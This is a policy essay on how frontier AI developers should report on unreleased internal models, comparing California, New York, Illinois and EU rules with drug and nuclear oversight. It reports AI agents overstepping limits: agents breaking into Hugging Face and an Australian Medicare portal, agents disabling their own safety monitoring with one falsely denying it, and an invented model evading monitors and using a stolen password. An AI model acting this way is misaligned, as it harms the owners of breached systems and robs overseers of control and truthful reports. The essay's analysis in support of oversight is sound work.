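- the rules that companies try to instil in their models
- the techniques they use to align and control them
- safety incidents and the results of related tests

The two camps signed for different reasons. *AI 2027* argues that self-improvement could set off an explosion in capability, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, to hold it back. In a footnote, Asterisk quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's admission that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely "if RSI [recursive self-improvement] is achieved". News of a laboratory's progress towards RSI would therefore help them test their thesis and help a government prepare.

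Yet a company could publish everything on the list without revealing the most relevant fact, which is how much of its AI research is done by AI.

### Tests before release

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI was dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, if it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if the government bypasses the normal legislative process to impose it. A measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

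They applied this scale to a rumoured executive order under which companies would volunteer their models for testing before release, and placed it relatively low. They accepted that such tests could help defenders, but their support was qualified because they thought the same governments might later license models or control what researchers could publish.

A test required before release doesn't apply to a model the developer never plans to release. The auditors in the November statement would have covered such models, so the later proposal is weaker in this respect.

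Compulsory reports on internal use do well on Narayanan and Kapoor's own scale. They would come before any harm but restrict very little, and a legislature could require them in the ordinary way. The burden would also fall on the right party. When a criminal misuses a chatbot, its maker can fairly object that somebody else did the harm, but a developer that runs an unreleased model on its own computers can't, because it is both the maker and the user. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in the same essay that Washington had taken no concrete action on transparency or auditing, even though both camps wanted it.

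### The closed loop

In September 2026, Narayanan posted a note on Substack, as aisnakeoil, responding to an Anthropic chart of how far AI had automated the company's work. The line for "Level 4" automation was heading towards 100 per cent, while Level 5 was still at zero. Narayanan thanked Anthropic for publishing the chart but disagreed with other readers who had taken it as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion.

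He compared it with what had happened to software engineers. A year earlier, people had expected an explosion of software once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies had since reached that point, but they were releasing software only moderately faster, and it wasn't clear that users were better off. He expected the same of Level 4. He wasn't sure what Level 5 meant but took it to be full autonomy on individual tasks, and he predicted that even this would cause no sudden break.

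He argued that humans don't have to approve every step, as long as they intervene at enough points and companies invest in understanding and controlling their models. A closed loop would leave nobody to intervene, and he called it a more "tractable" target for regulation than superintelligence or thresholds of harm. He welcomed OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely".

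Before this proposal, Narayanan had mainly wanted companies to tell people what they were doing. A rule against closing the loop would instead limit how they develop AI, perhaps before any harm had occurred. He didn't say what the rule should require or how a regulator would recognise a loop that was almost closed.

The policy analyst Dean Ball had considered the second problem in February, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the first of two essays in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He isn't a gradualist, since he thinks superintelligence could plausibly follow within months or a couple of years of automated research. He argues that the automation of research will probably not arrive as one recognisable event and will happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". Nobody may therefore be able to tell when a law that depends on AI taking over research should take effect.

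Ball nevertheless opposed setting safety standards for AI research at that stage, because he doubted that officials could write good ones. He proposed in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that federally supervised private organisations of experts check whether developers kept their own safety promises. These organisations would also report to the government on what automated research meant for jobs, competition and national security. Insurers could require such checks without a new law by refusing to cover developers that failed them.

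Ball modelled the idea on financial auditing, which he estimated, using an AI tool, costs public companies less than 0.1 per cent of their revenue on average. That figure may not hold for AI laboratories, because their inspectors would need skills that developers pay very highly for. Ball also acknowledged that the checks could become too expensive for new companies, that the inspectors could grow too close to the industry, or that the process could become a formality.

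### What a useful report would contain

None of these proposals provides a form that a company could fill in. The most detailed attempt is *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), which four researchers in the MATS programme presented at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July. It sorts the information into four categories. The table lists the main items in each and what the developer could lose by disclosing them.

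| Category | What the developer would disclose | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the internal model is related to public ones; where it is far ahead of them; its scores on a few tests of AI research; its share of the computing power spent on running models internally | Rivals learn about strategy or a coming model and may speed up; the hardest tests are expensive to run |
| Usage | The kinds of task it does; how long it works without human steering; the share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews, and how | Rivals learn how the company works; light supervision attracts criticism |
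| Safety mitigations | How staff monitor and restrict the model; how hard they have tried to defeat their own safeguards; its scores on tests for misalignment | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn what to evade; poor results are embarrassing |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; staff rules and channels for reporting incidents; which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond; how often it revises all this | Weak management becomes visible; managers may avoid looking for problems they would have to disclose; rivals can use one company's low standards to excuse their own |

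Charnock and colleagues would limit most of these drawbacks by having the developer write a general summary for the public and a detailed account for regulators and trusted assessors. They also point out that companies already volunteer a lot of information. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it had set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before deploying it widely inside the company.

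The rules gradualists propose would cover any model that a developer uses for sensitive work, such as AI research, safety tests or making training data, whether or not customers can use it. This is sensible because rules limited to unreleased models would stop applying on the day of release, even though the developer might keep using the model for months to build its successor.

They would also separate the report from the system card, the document that a developer typically publishes with a new model. A card is published only when a model is released, and it may omit research that didn't contribute to that model. They prefer a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly.

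They prioritise four questions for developers that can't manage the whole list. Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what would it do about them? How do its internal models differ in capability from its public ones? What safeguards do they have? And what share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? They chose these questions partly because answering them imposes little burden, but that choice limits their usefulness for resilience. Two of the four are about the company's precautions, and the answers would help a regulator judge the company but wouldn't help a hospital or a software maker work out what to prepare for. The question about capabilities is the most valuable for resilience, and the one about human review comes closest to Narayanan's closed loop.

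### How much of the research does AI do?

Automation can be measured in several ways, each capturing something different. The simplest measure is spending. The OpenAI chart that led Willison to guess when staff had gained a new model showed that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from about $150 in June to roughly $600 by late August. A regulator could easily collect this figure every month. But spending also rises when agents waste effort or when a company switches to a more expensive model for the same work.

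Another measure is the share of tasks that people hand to AI, as in Anthropic's chart. Narayanan's comparison with software engineers suggests that a company can approach 100 per cent without much change in what it achieves. He also had difficulty working out what Level 5 meant, which shows why such a scale needs a common definition. Without one, two companies could use the same term for quite different amounts of autonomy.

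A government would most like to know how much faster AI capabilities are improving as a result. Ball's first essay suggests how widely this could vary. He starts from Amodei's estimate that, each year, better methods let a laboratory get about four times as much from the same computing power. If many automated researchers found only a few extra improvements, that yearly factor might rise to 4.8, or it might double to 8. If improvements grew in line with a tenfold increase in the number of researchers, which Ball thinks unlikely, it would reach 40. Two developers could therefore report the same degree of automation while one was improving its methods more than eight times as much as the other.

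Productivity figures also can't establish how fast science is advancing, because people can see that they are working faster but can judge progress only in retrospect. Narayanan describes what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual scientists produce more while science as a whole, by most measures, advances more slowly. He suspects AI could make this worse, since researchers who all rely on similar models may end up with similar ideas.

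Recording human review is less ambitious than measuring progress, but it suits Narayanan's purpose better because a rule about closed loops would depend on whether people are still in the process. Charnock and colleagues ask how people review changes as well as how many they review. The method matters because, as Narayanan and Kapoor warned in their 2025 essay, a person who has to approve every decision tends to start approving them automatically. A count of reviewed changes could therefore include many that received little scrutiny.

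So a useful report has to include several of these numbers, in the same form each quarter, because changes between quarters are easier to interpret than any single value.

### A specimen report

Suppose a company called Alder sells a model named Alder 4 and has finished a better one, Alder 5, which it uses only internally. Its report for the 90 days from 1 July to 28 September might look like this. All the figures are invented.

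| Item | Public version | Regulator's version |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to public models | Successor to Alder 4; no release date | Training ended on 3 July; staff began using it on 10 July |
| Capabilities | Much better than Alder 4 at finding software flaws; similar in biology | Time horizon of 80 hours, against 27 for Alder 4; working attacks on 31 of 50 test programs, against 9 |
| Usage | Writes code, runs experiments and makes training data for Alder 6 | 62% of the computing power spent on running models internally in September, up from 20% in July; often works for a day without human steering |
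| Effect on research | Speeds up some tasks | In a randomised trial, staff did in 5 hours what took 8 with Alder 4 |
| Human review | Experts review many changes to the training process | Experts reviewed 71% of changes in July and 44% in September; Alder 4 reviewed the rest |
| Safety mitigations | Automated monitoring of every session | The model got past the monitor in 6 of 200 staged attempts |
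| Incidents | One, with no effect outside the company | On 9 September an agent used an employee's password to enter a computing cluster; staff stopped it after 40 minutes |
| Governance | No unsupervised access to model weights or customer data | 140 employees have access; the head of safety can suspend use |

The regulator learns that Alder 5 can handle tasks about three times as long as its public predecessor can. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is a lead of five to six months. The result on test programs is more urgent because it suggests that software makers need to prepare for a new kind of attacker. They could learn from the public version of the report that something had changed, but they would need details or access to the model to do much about it.

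The most important figures are those for human review. Expert review fell by 27 percentage points between July and September, or 13.5 a month. If that continued, experts would be reviewing only about 4 per cent of changes in December, when the next report is due. Nothing in the September report is a catastrophe, and Alder could fairly say that people still reviewed almost half the changes. But a regulator who simply filed it and waited for the next one might find that almost all changes were by then being made without human review.

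The public version hides this completely. "Many changes" is true of July and still just about true of September.

### Who reads the report, and what happens next?

The November statement calls for information to be made public, while Charnock and colleagues would divide it among the public, regulators and trusted assessors. An older proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), would also give key information to independent experts from universities and civil society, who would advise developers and governments. In *Import AI 456*, Clark (2026) describes a plan called "radical optionality", under which governments would also share sensitive information with one another. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would have to file such reports.

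All these lists leave out those who would have to build the defences. In the Alder case, those are the companies whose programs resemble the 31 that the model broke into. A regulator could pass the finding on to them, and the ninth point of the November statement gives governments a coordinating role that seems to include this. But no proposal specifies who would decide which companies to warn, or how to keep attackers from using the warning as a list of targets.

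How soon a report arrives matters as much as who receives it. A 90-day cycle is reasonable for slow changes such as the fall in human review, but too slow for an emergency. OpenAI trained its Navier–Stokes model, set it to work and announced the proof within 12 days. After the alarm on 27 June, a quarterly report would almost certainly have come too late to help Hugging Face, whereas one due within days might have arrived before the break-in. Alder's regulator hears about the stolen password 19 days after the theft.

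Charnock and colleagues would deal with part of this by requiring an early report after a significant change, but they leave others to define "significant". They mention a promising definition from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, under which a developer reports again whenever something invalidates its published argument that the model is safe. A company then doesn't have to write a long report when nothing has changed. However, the company itself judges whether its argument still holds, and if it is in a hurry, it has an incentive to decide that it does.

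The proposals are vaguest about what should happen when a report contains worrying findings. A regulator has to know in advance which findings require a response, even though gradualists have good reason to be wary of fixed thresholds, which can be arbitrary and soon out of date. In Alder's case, the regulator could arrange early access for the defenders most at risk if an unreleased model is far better than public ones at breaking into software. If experts review fewer than half of the changes to the training process, the regulator would send someone to find out why and could require more review.

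Both responses fit the resilience approach, and neither involves stopping the research. The harder case is a company that refuses to restore human review, or can't do so without losing its lead. Narayanan's note implies that the government should then be able to regulate the loop itself, but he doesn't say whether it could order the company to stop using the model. His proposal should meet the standard he and Kapoor set in May, when they challenged people who favour restrictions to say exactly where they would draw the line and warned that their demands would otherwise keep growing.

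### Extension or concession?

Gradualists have favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers from the start. The 2025 essay included all three among its "no regret" policies. Requiring laboratories to report on unreleased models applies the same tools at an earlier stage.

The reasons for it are harder to reconcile with the original essay. If risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and the speed of progress in methods hardly matters, a government needn't hurry to learn what a laboratory has in private. Yet seven months later, Narayanan and Kapoor signed a statement that rapid gains in secret could be catastrophic. They could reply that they had said only "primarily", and that they feared the sudden deployment that might follow, but this doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, where the harm came before any release. So they have conceded that their first account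 of where to look was incomplete, which is less damaging to an approach that relies on learning from experience than it would be to most. They have not conceded that resilience was the wrong response to what they might find.

A rule against closing the loop would depart further from resilience than a reporting requirement would. If it let a government stop a company's research before anyone had been harmed, it would be precaution in Marchant and Stevens's sense, which gradualists chose resilience largely to avoid. It might still be justified, since Marchant and Stevens accepted precaution against serious and irreversible dangers. A legislature could require the reports before deciding whether the rule is justified, and would need them to enforce it, because outsiders have no other regular way to learn how much of the work people still check.

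## What must developers already report about unreleased models?

As of December 2026, California and the European Union require reports of this kind. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and the EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

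All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York took both thresholds from California, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The strictest European duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the state threshold.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
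|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Training | No report | Company files its name, owners and contacts before it starts | Same as New York | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations |
| Internal use | Summary of risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Same, to the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any other schedule | Same, to the state emergency agency, which must agree to any other schedule | General safety framework to the EU's AI Office; a detailed report only if internal use counts as putting the model on the market |
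| Release | Report with summaries of risk assessments, by the release date | Same | Same, in machine-readable form | Detailed report to the AI Office |
| Incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that one has occurred | Same, and also to the attorney general | Within 2 to 15 days, to the AI Office |
| Open to the public | Frameworks and release reports; anonymised incident data from 2027 | Same, with incident data from 2028 | Same, with incident data from 2029, plus redacted audits | Mostly not |
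| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million, in an earlier text of the bill | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under all three state laws, a developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours about an incident that puts lives in imminent danger.

### California, from training to release

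Suppose California's law applied to Alder, the invented company that keeps its best model, Alder 5, for its own staff. Alder would have to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from its own use of its models, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. Training Alder 5 would not trigger a report.

If Alder assesses the catastrophic risk from using Alder 5 internally, it has to send the state a summary. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if it involves the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control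 of its developer or user.

Much of what made Alder's specimen report useful falls outside this definition. The state would probably learn from the summary that Alder 5 had broken into test programs, because the definition covers cyberattacks. But Alder could leave out the model's time horizon and the fall from 71 to 44 per cent in expert review of work on its successor, unless its own risk assessment relied on them.

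The duty to publish a report on a particular model begins when the developer makes it available to a third party. Selected partners count as third parties unless they have access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic let outside organisations use Mythos Preview to find flaws in software, which would probably count as a release under the act even though the public couldn't use the model.

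A developer also breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of such a breach, saying it hadn't published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can notice when a public document is missing, but if a developer fails to send a confidential summary about an unreleased model, probably only the state office and the company's own staff will know.

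Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Even for the smallest company with these duties, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Embarrassment may therefore deter companies more than the fine does, but a confidential report carries little risk of it.

### Which incidents count?

California requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", and New York and Illinois use the same list:

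- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

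All but the last require harm to have occurred. If a thief copied Alder 5, Alder would have no duty to report the theft under these provisions until somebody was hurt or a catastrophe followed. That is too late for an unreleased model, because news of the theft may be the only warning outsiders get. The part of California's act that protects whistleblowers defines theft more broadly, to include cases that lead only to property damage. The legislature could have used that definition for incident reports too.

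The attack on Hugging Face did not meet the definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the act but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

OpenAI has since disclosed other incidents. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

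That denial comes closest to the deception the state laws describe. But OpenAI suggested the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, and it could also argue that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because California keeps incident reports out of its public records.

### What New York and Illinois add

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives officials more control by requiring a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. The resulting list resembles the register that Casper and colleagues proposed, except that it covers companies instead of models. A regulator, which presumably already knows about Alder, would not learn from the filing that Alder 5 exists.

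New York also allows its officials to pass summaries about internal use to other government bodies. California's act expressly allows this for incident reports and whistleblowers' complaints, but doesn't mention the summaries. More importantly, New York's regulator can consider additional reporting requirements by rule, without a new law. This suits a resilience approach, because the regulator may be able to ask for better summaries if the quarterly ones turn out to be useless.

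Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

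These audits cover the risk summaries on internal use, so an outsider could find out whether a developer had omitted something. But the auditor checks whether the company complies with the law and follows its framework, not how good the framework is, so a developer with low standards could pass.

Employees may also reveal information about unreleased models. California protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties has to rely on general labour law. An earlier version of Illinois's bill included similar protections, but New York's act does not.

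### Europe's unresolved question

The European rules come closest to a reporting duty that begins with training. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, or of learning that it will. But the Act applies to models on the European market, and it is unclear whether that includes a model that only its developer uses.

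Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, think the EU AI Act usually applies to models that a company uses only internally. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU. Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, treats a model built into such a system as being on the market. Systems made solely for scientific research are exempt, but Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption doesn't cover a company using AI to develop commercial models faster.

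The recital offers some further support. It exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights, but says models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations. Frontier models are in that category. But Kwon and Casper acknowledge that key boundaries are untested, and a model used only by engineers in San Francisco may fall outside the Act.

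Companies can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release it. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include the theft of weights. This is much better than California's rule for an unreleased model, which doesn't require a report until someone is injured.

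The Code requires less reporting on ordinary internal use. Kwon and Casper say that the AI Office would receive a general description of a company's safety procedures for an internal model, because detailed reports are due only when a model goes on the market. They don't reconcile this with their reading of Recital 97, that using a model internally can count as putting it on the market. When it does, it should trigger the detailed report as well.

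### How an unreleased model can escape oversight

Kwon and Casper compared the European rules with SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill. They found three gaps that could let internal models escape oversight: unclear scope, assessments made at a single point in time, and information that only the developer has.

The state laws require developers to review their precautions before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but don't define the word. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. The quarterly summaries have no such threshold, so Kwon and Casper overstate the problem when they treat extensive use as the point at which duties begin. But the summaries cover only assessments that the developer has made, using methods it chose.

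Assessments at a single point in time suit products that change only when a new version comes out, but an internal model can change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further and connecting it to new tools. Each change may be too small to report under criteria the company wrote itself, yet by March the model may be far more capable. The European Code requires a new assessment after a material change, but the developer decides which changes are material.

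Kwon and Casper call the remaining gap "information asymmetry". Regulators can't find out for themselves which internal models exist, what those models can do or how staff use them. They may have the power to demand documents but not know what to ask for. The federal bill, introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But its ban on non-compliant models applies only at release. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could break the rules for years without anyone outside noticing.

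The difficulty is less severe for the largest developers than Kwon and Casper suggest. Few companies can train models on this scale, and officials already know who they are. But officials don't have a list of each company's models, and New York's register won't provide one. They also can't check a summary against the underlying data. Illinois's audit requirement, which became law after Kwon and Casper wrote, should help with this from 2028, though only once a year.

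Kwon and Casper suggest, as one possible remedy, basing duties on how a model is used instead of what its developer calls it. For example, a model might qualify if the company relied on it for important work, gave it access to sensitive systems or ran it with fewer safeguards than its products have. The regulator would still depend on the company to disclose this. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check but might not reflect danger. The 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes equations would probably have exceeded it while doing harmless mathematics.

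Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied more on companies' promises. In late September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined the meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). The commitments include internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight.

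These measures could apply to an unreleased model as easily as to a product, but the accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

State law could make some of the promises enforceable sooner. If a company wrote the accord's audits into its published safety framework, California could fine it for skipping them. California can also accept federal guidance on incident reporting in place of its own rules if the guidance is at least roughly as strict. A developer that opted into the guidance would then break state law if it failed to comply. The accord is unlikely to qualify as such guidance because its reported commitments concern controls and audits rather than incident reporting.

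Federal testing has a similar weakness because it relies on companies to volunteer. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give government testers access to major new models before release. The executive order that Narayanan and Kapoor discussed in May 2026 would also have been voluntary. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make participation compulsory and could cover models in internal use, but it was still a proposal when Kwon and Casper examined it.

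### The Medicare test

An incident in Australia shows how much these rules would have achieved. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

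OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days after that. It wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He also complained to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Three other government systems may have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

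None of the three state laws would have required OpenAI to report the breach, even if all of them had been in force. Nobody was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the published account doesn't suggest that the agent deceived OpenAI. The European Code might have required a report if the model was within its scope and the breach was serious enough, but both conditions are doubtful.

A broader definition would have helped somewhat. The table assumes that every rule covered the breach and that OpenAI discovered it on 12 August.

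| Rule | Latest date for a report | Head start on OpenAI's email of 10 September | Who would have received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 27 August | 14 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | 15 August | 26 days | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | 15 August | 26 days | The state emergency agency and attorney general |
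| European Code | 17 August | 24 days | The EU's AI Office |

The last column lists nobody in Australia. California and Illinois may forward incident reports to the federal government, which could then have contacted the Australian government. New York may share them with "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign government. But all this is optional. None of the reporting duties in the state laws requires a developer to tell the victim, which here was Services Australia, the only organisation that could have repaired the portal.

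A shorter deadline would also not have reduced the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because each deadline starts when the developer finds out. A strict deadline could even discourage a company from searching old records for incidents it would then have to report. To shorten that part of the delay, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents as they work, or at least to review the records regularly.

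The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived. By then, 92 days had passed since the agent broke in, and OpenAI had known about it for at least 38 days.

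## What do disclosure rules for drugs, nuclear plants and pathogen research show?

OpenAI waited 29 days to tell Services Australia about a breach it had already recorded. The operator of an American nuclear plant must report within eight hours a fault that could have stopped the plant from cooling its reactor, even if the cooling never failed. Drug trials and research on dangerous pathogens also have reporting duties, and in all three fields officials have to learn about the work before any customer benefits from it.

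Amodei thinks cars, aircraft and drugs are currently the best comparison for AI regulation, and that the most powerful systems may later need rules more like those for nuclear materials. Stix and colleagues reviewed seven kinds of regulated product, including drugs and experimental reactors. They concentrated on pathogens, chemicals and pesticides because harm from these, like harm from AI, can spread quickly and be hard to reverse.

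### Drugs: a filing before the first human dose

A drug company can test a new compound in dishes and on laboratory animals without applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. The company must file an investigational new drug application before testing the compound on people. *Investigational New Drug Application*, in the online code of US federal regulations (eCFR), allows the trial to start after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

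The FDA objects by ordering a clinical hold, which it can do by telephone if it explains its reasons in writing within 30 days. It can order a hold if the trial is too dangerous or if the application doesn't contain enough information to judge the danger, so a company gains nothing by leaving out unfavorable results. The rules also apply when a company's own employees run the trial.

The company must also file an amendment with the FDA and get an ethics committee's approval before making significant changes, such as raising the dose, treating people for longer or dropping a safety test. It can make a change before doing so only to remove an immediate hazard. This requirement addresses the problem Kwon and Casper described in AI, where a model keeps changing after its developer has assessed it.

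During a drug trial, the company has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or seven days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. The 15 days begin when the company decides that the information qualifies, but the seven days begin when the information arrives, so deliberating doesn't extend the shorter deadline. The company must also report animal or laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people, even if nobody has been hurt. The 15-day reports go to the FDA and to every researcher receiving the drug from the company, so a doctor can stop a treatment because of a reaction in a patient elsewhere.

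The public may know nothing about any of this. The FDA doesn't disclose that an application exists unless the company has already done so, and it protects trade secrets such as manufacturing methods. FDA staff check the application and can inspect the company's records. The agency can end a trial if the company has made a false statement about something important or failed to file a required report. The company usually gets 30 days to respond, but if people are in immediate danger, the FDA must end the trial at once.

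Even so, people can miss a danger they have a duty to report. In 1993, five of the 15 patients in a trial at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) died after taking fialuridine, an experimental drug for hepatitis B that destroyed their livers. Animal tests had not predicted this. Some patients in earlier trials had also died, but their doctors had blamed hepatitis or other illnesses. A duty to report suspected reactions works only if somebody suspects the drug, and doctors can easily mistake liver failure caused by a hepatitis drug for an effect of the disease. OpenAI's staff may have made a similar mistake when they let their test continue after the alarm on 27 June.

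### Nuclear plants: deadlines in hours and inspectors on site

A power company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a reactor and to run it, and can apply for both in a combined licence. Opponents can contest the application at a hearing. After the plant starts up, the operator must telephone the NRC about certain events, which eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* lists by urgency.

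- **Within one hour:** a declared emergency, or an emergency decision to depart from the plant's technical specifications, the limits within which it must run.
- **Within four hours:** a shutdown that those limits require, or a safety event about which the company plans to issue a news release.
- **Within eight hours:** serious damage to a safety barrier, or the discovery of a fault that could have prevented the operator from shutting down or cooling the reactor.

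The NRC wants to know this quickly so it can step in if necessary or, according to its guidance, so it has accurate information when the public is worried.

Rules like these would have covered much of what the AI laws missed in 2026. Three of California's four kinds of reportable AI incident require actual harm, whereas nuclear plant operators must report a fault that could have disabled a plant's safety systems. They must also report events they discover up to three years after they happened. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach within hours of recording it, even though the breach was weeks old by then.

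The nuclear rules also sensibly distinguish between planned and unplanned events during tests. Engineers needn't report setting off an emergency system as part of a planned test, but they must report it if the system goes off during the test in a way that wasn't part of the plan. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents likewise happened during a test and wasn't part of the plan.

Each nuclear plant also has at least two resident inspectors, who work there every day for the NRC. According to the NRC, the programme began in 1978 and has about 150 inspectors. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch repairs and ask employees about safety concerns. The law requires the plant to give NRC staff "unfettered access". To keep inspectors independent, the NRC discourages them from socialising with plant employees and limits them to seven years at a plant. Resident inspectors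 and bank supervisors are obvious models for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have roughly the same access as an AI company's employees.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes most event notices but withholds security details and companies' design secrets. The industry also shares information privately through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which plant owners set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The institute collects reports of equipment failures and near misses and passes the lessons to other plants. It keeps its assessments of individual plants confidential so that operators will speak frankly. AI developers could share reports of sandbox escapes in the same way, though they compete with one another far more directly than power stations in distant states do.

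Inspectors can miss serious damage even when they work on site. In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted the operator of Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant with resident inspectors, to check its reactor lid for cracks. The company persuaded the NRC to let it wait until February 2002, partly by misrepresenting its earlier inspections. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of the lid's steel, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the coolant. In 2006 the company accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

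The NRC can order a plant to shut down and can investigate and penalize operators who mislead it. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports, in separate publications, that the NRC took 71 enforcement actions of the more serious kind in 2025 and that its investigations office opened 90 cases in the 2025 fiscal year.

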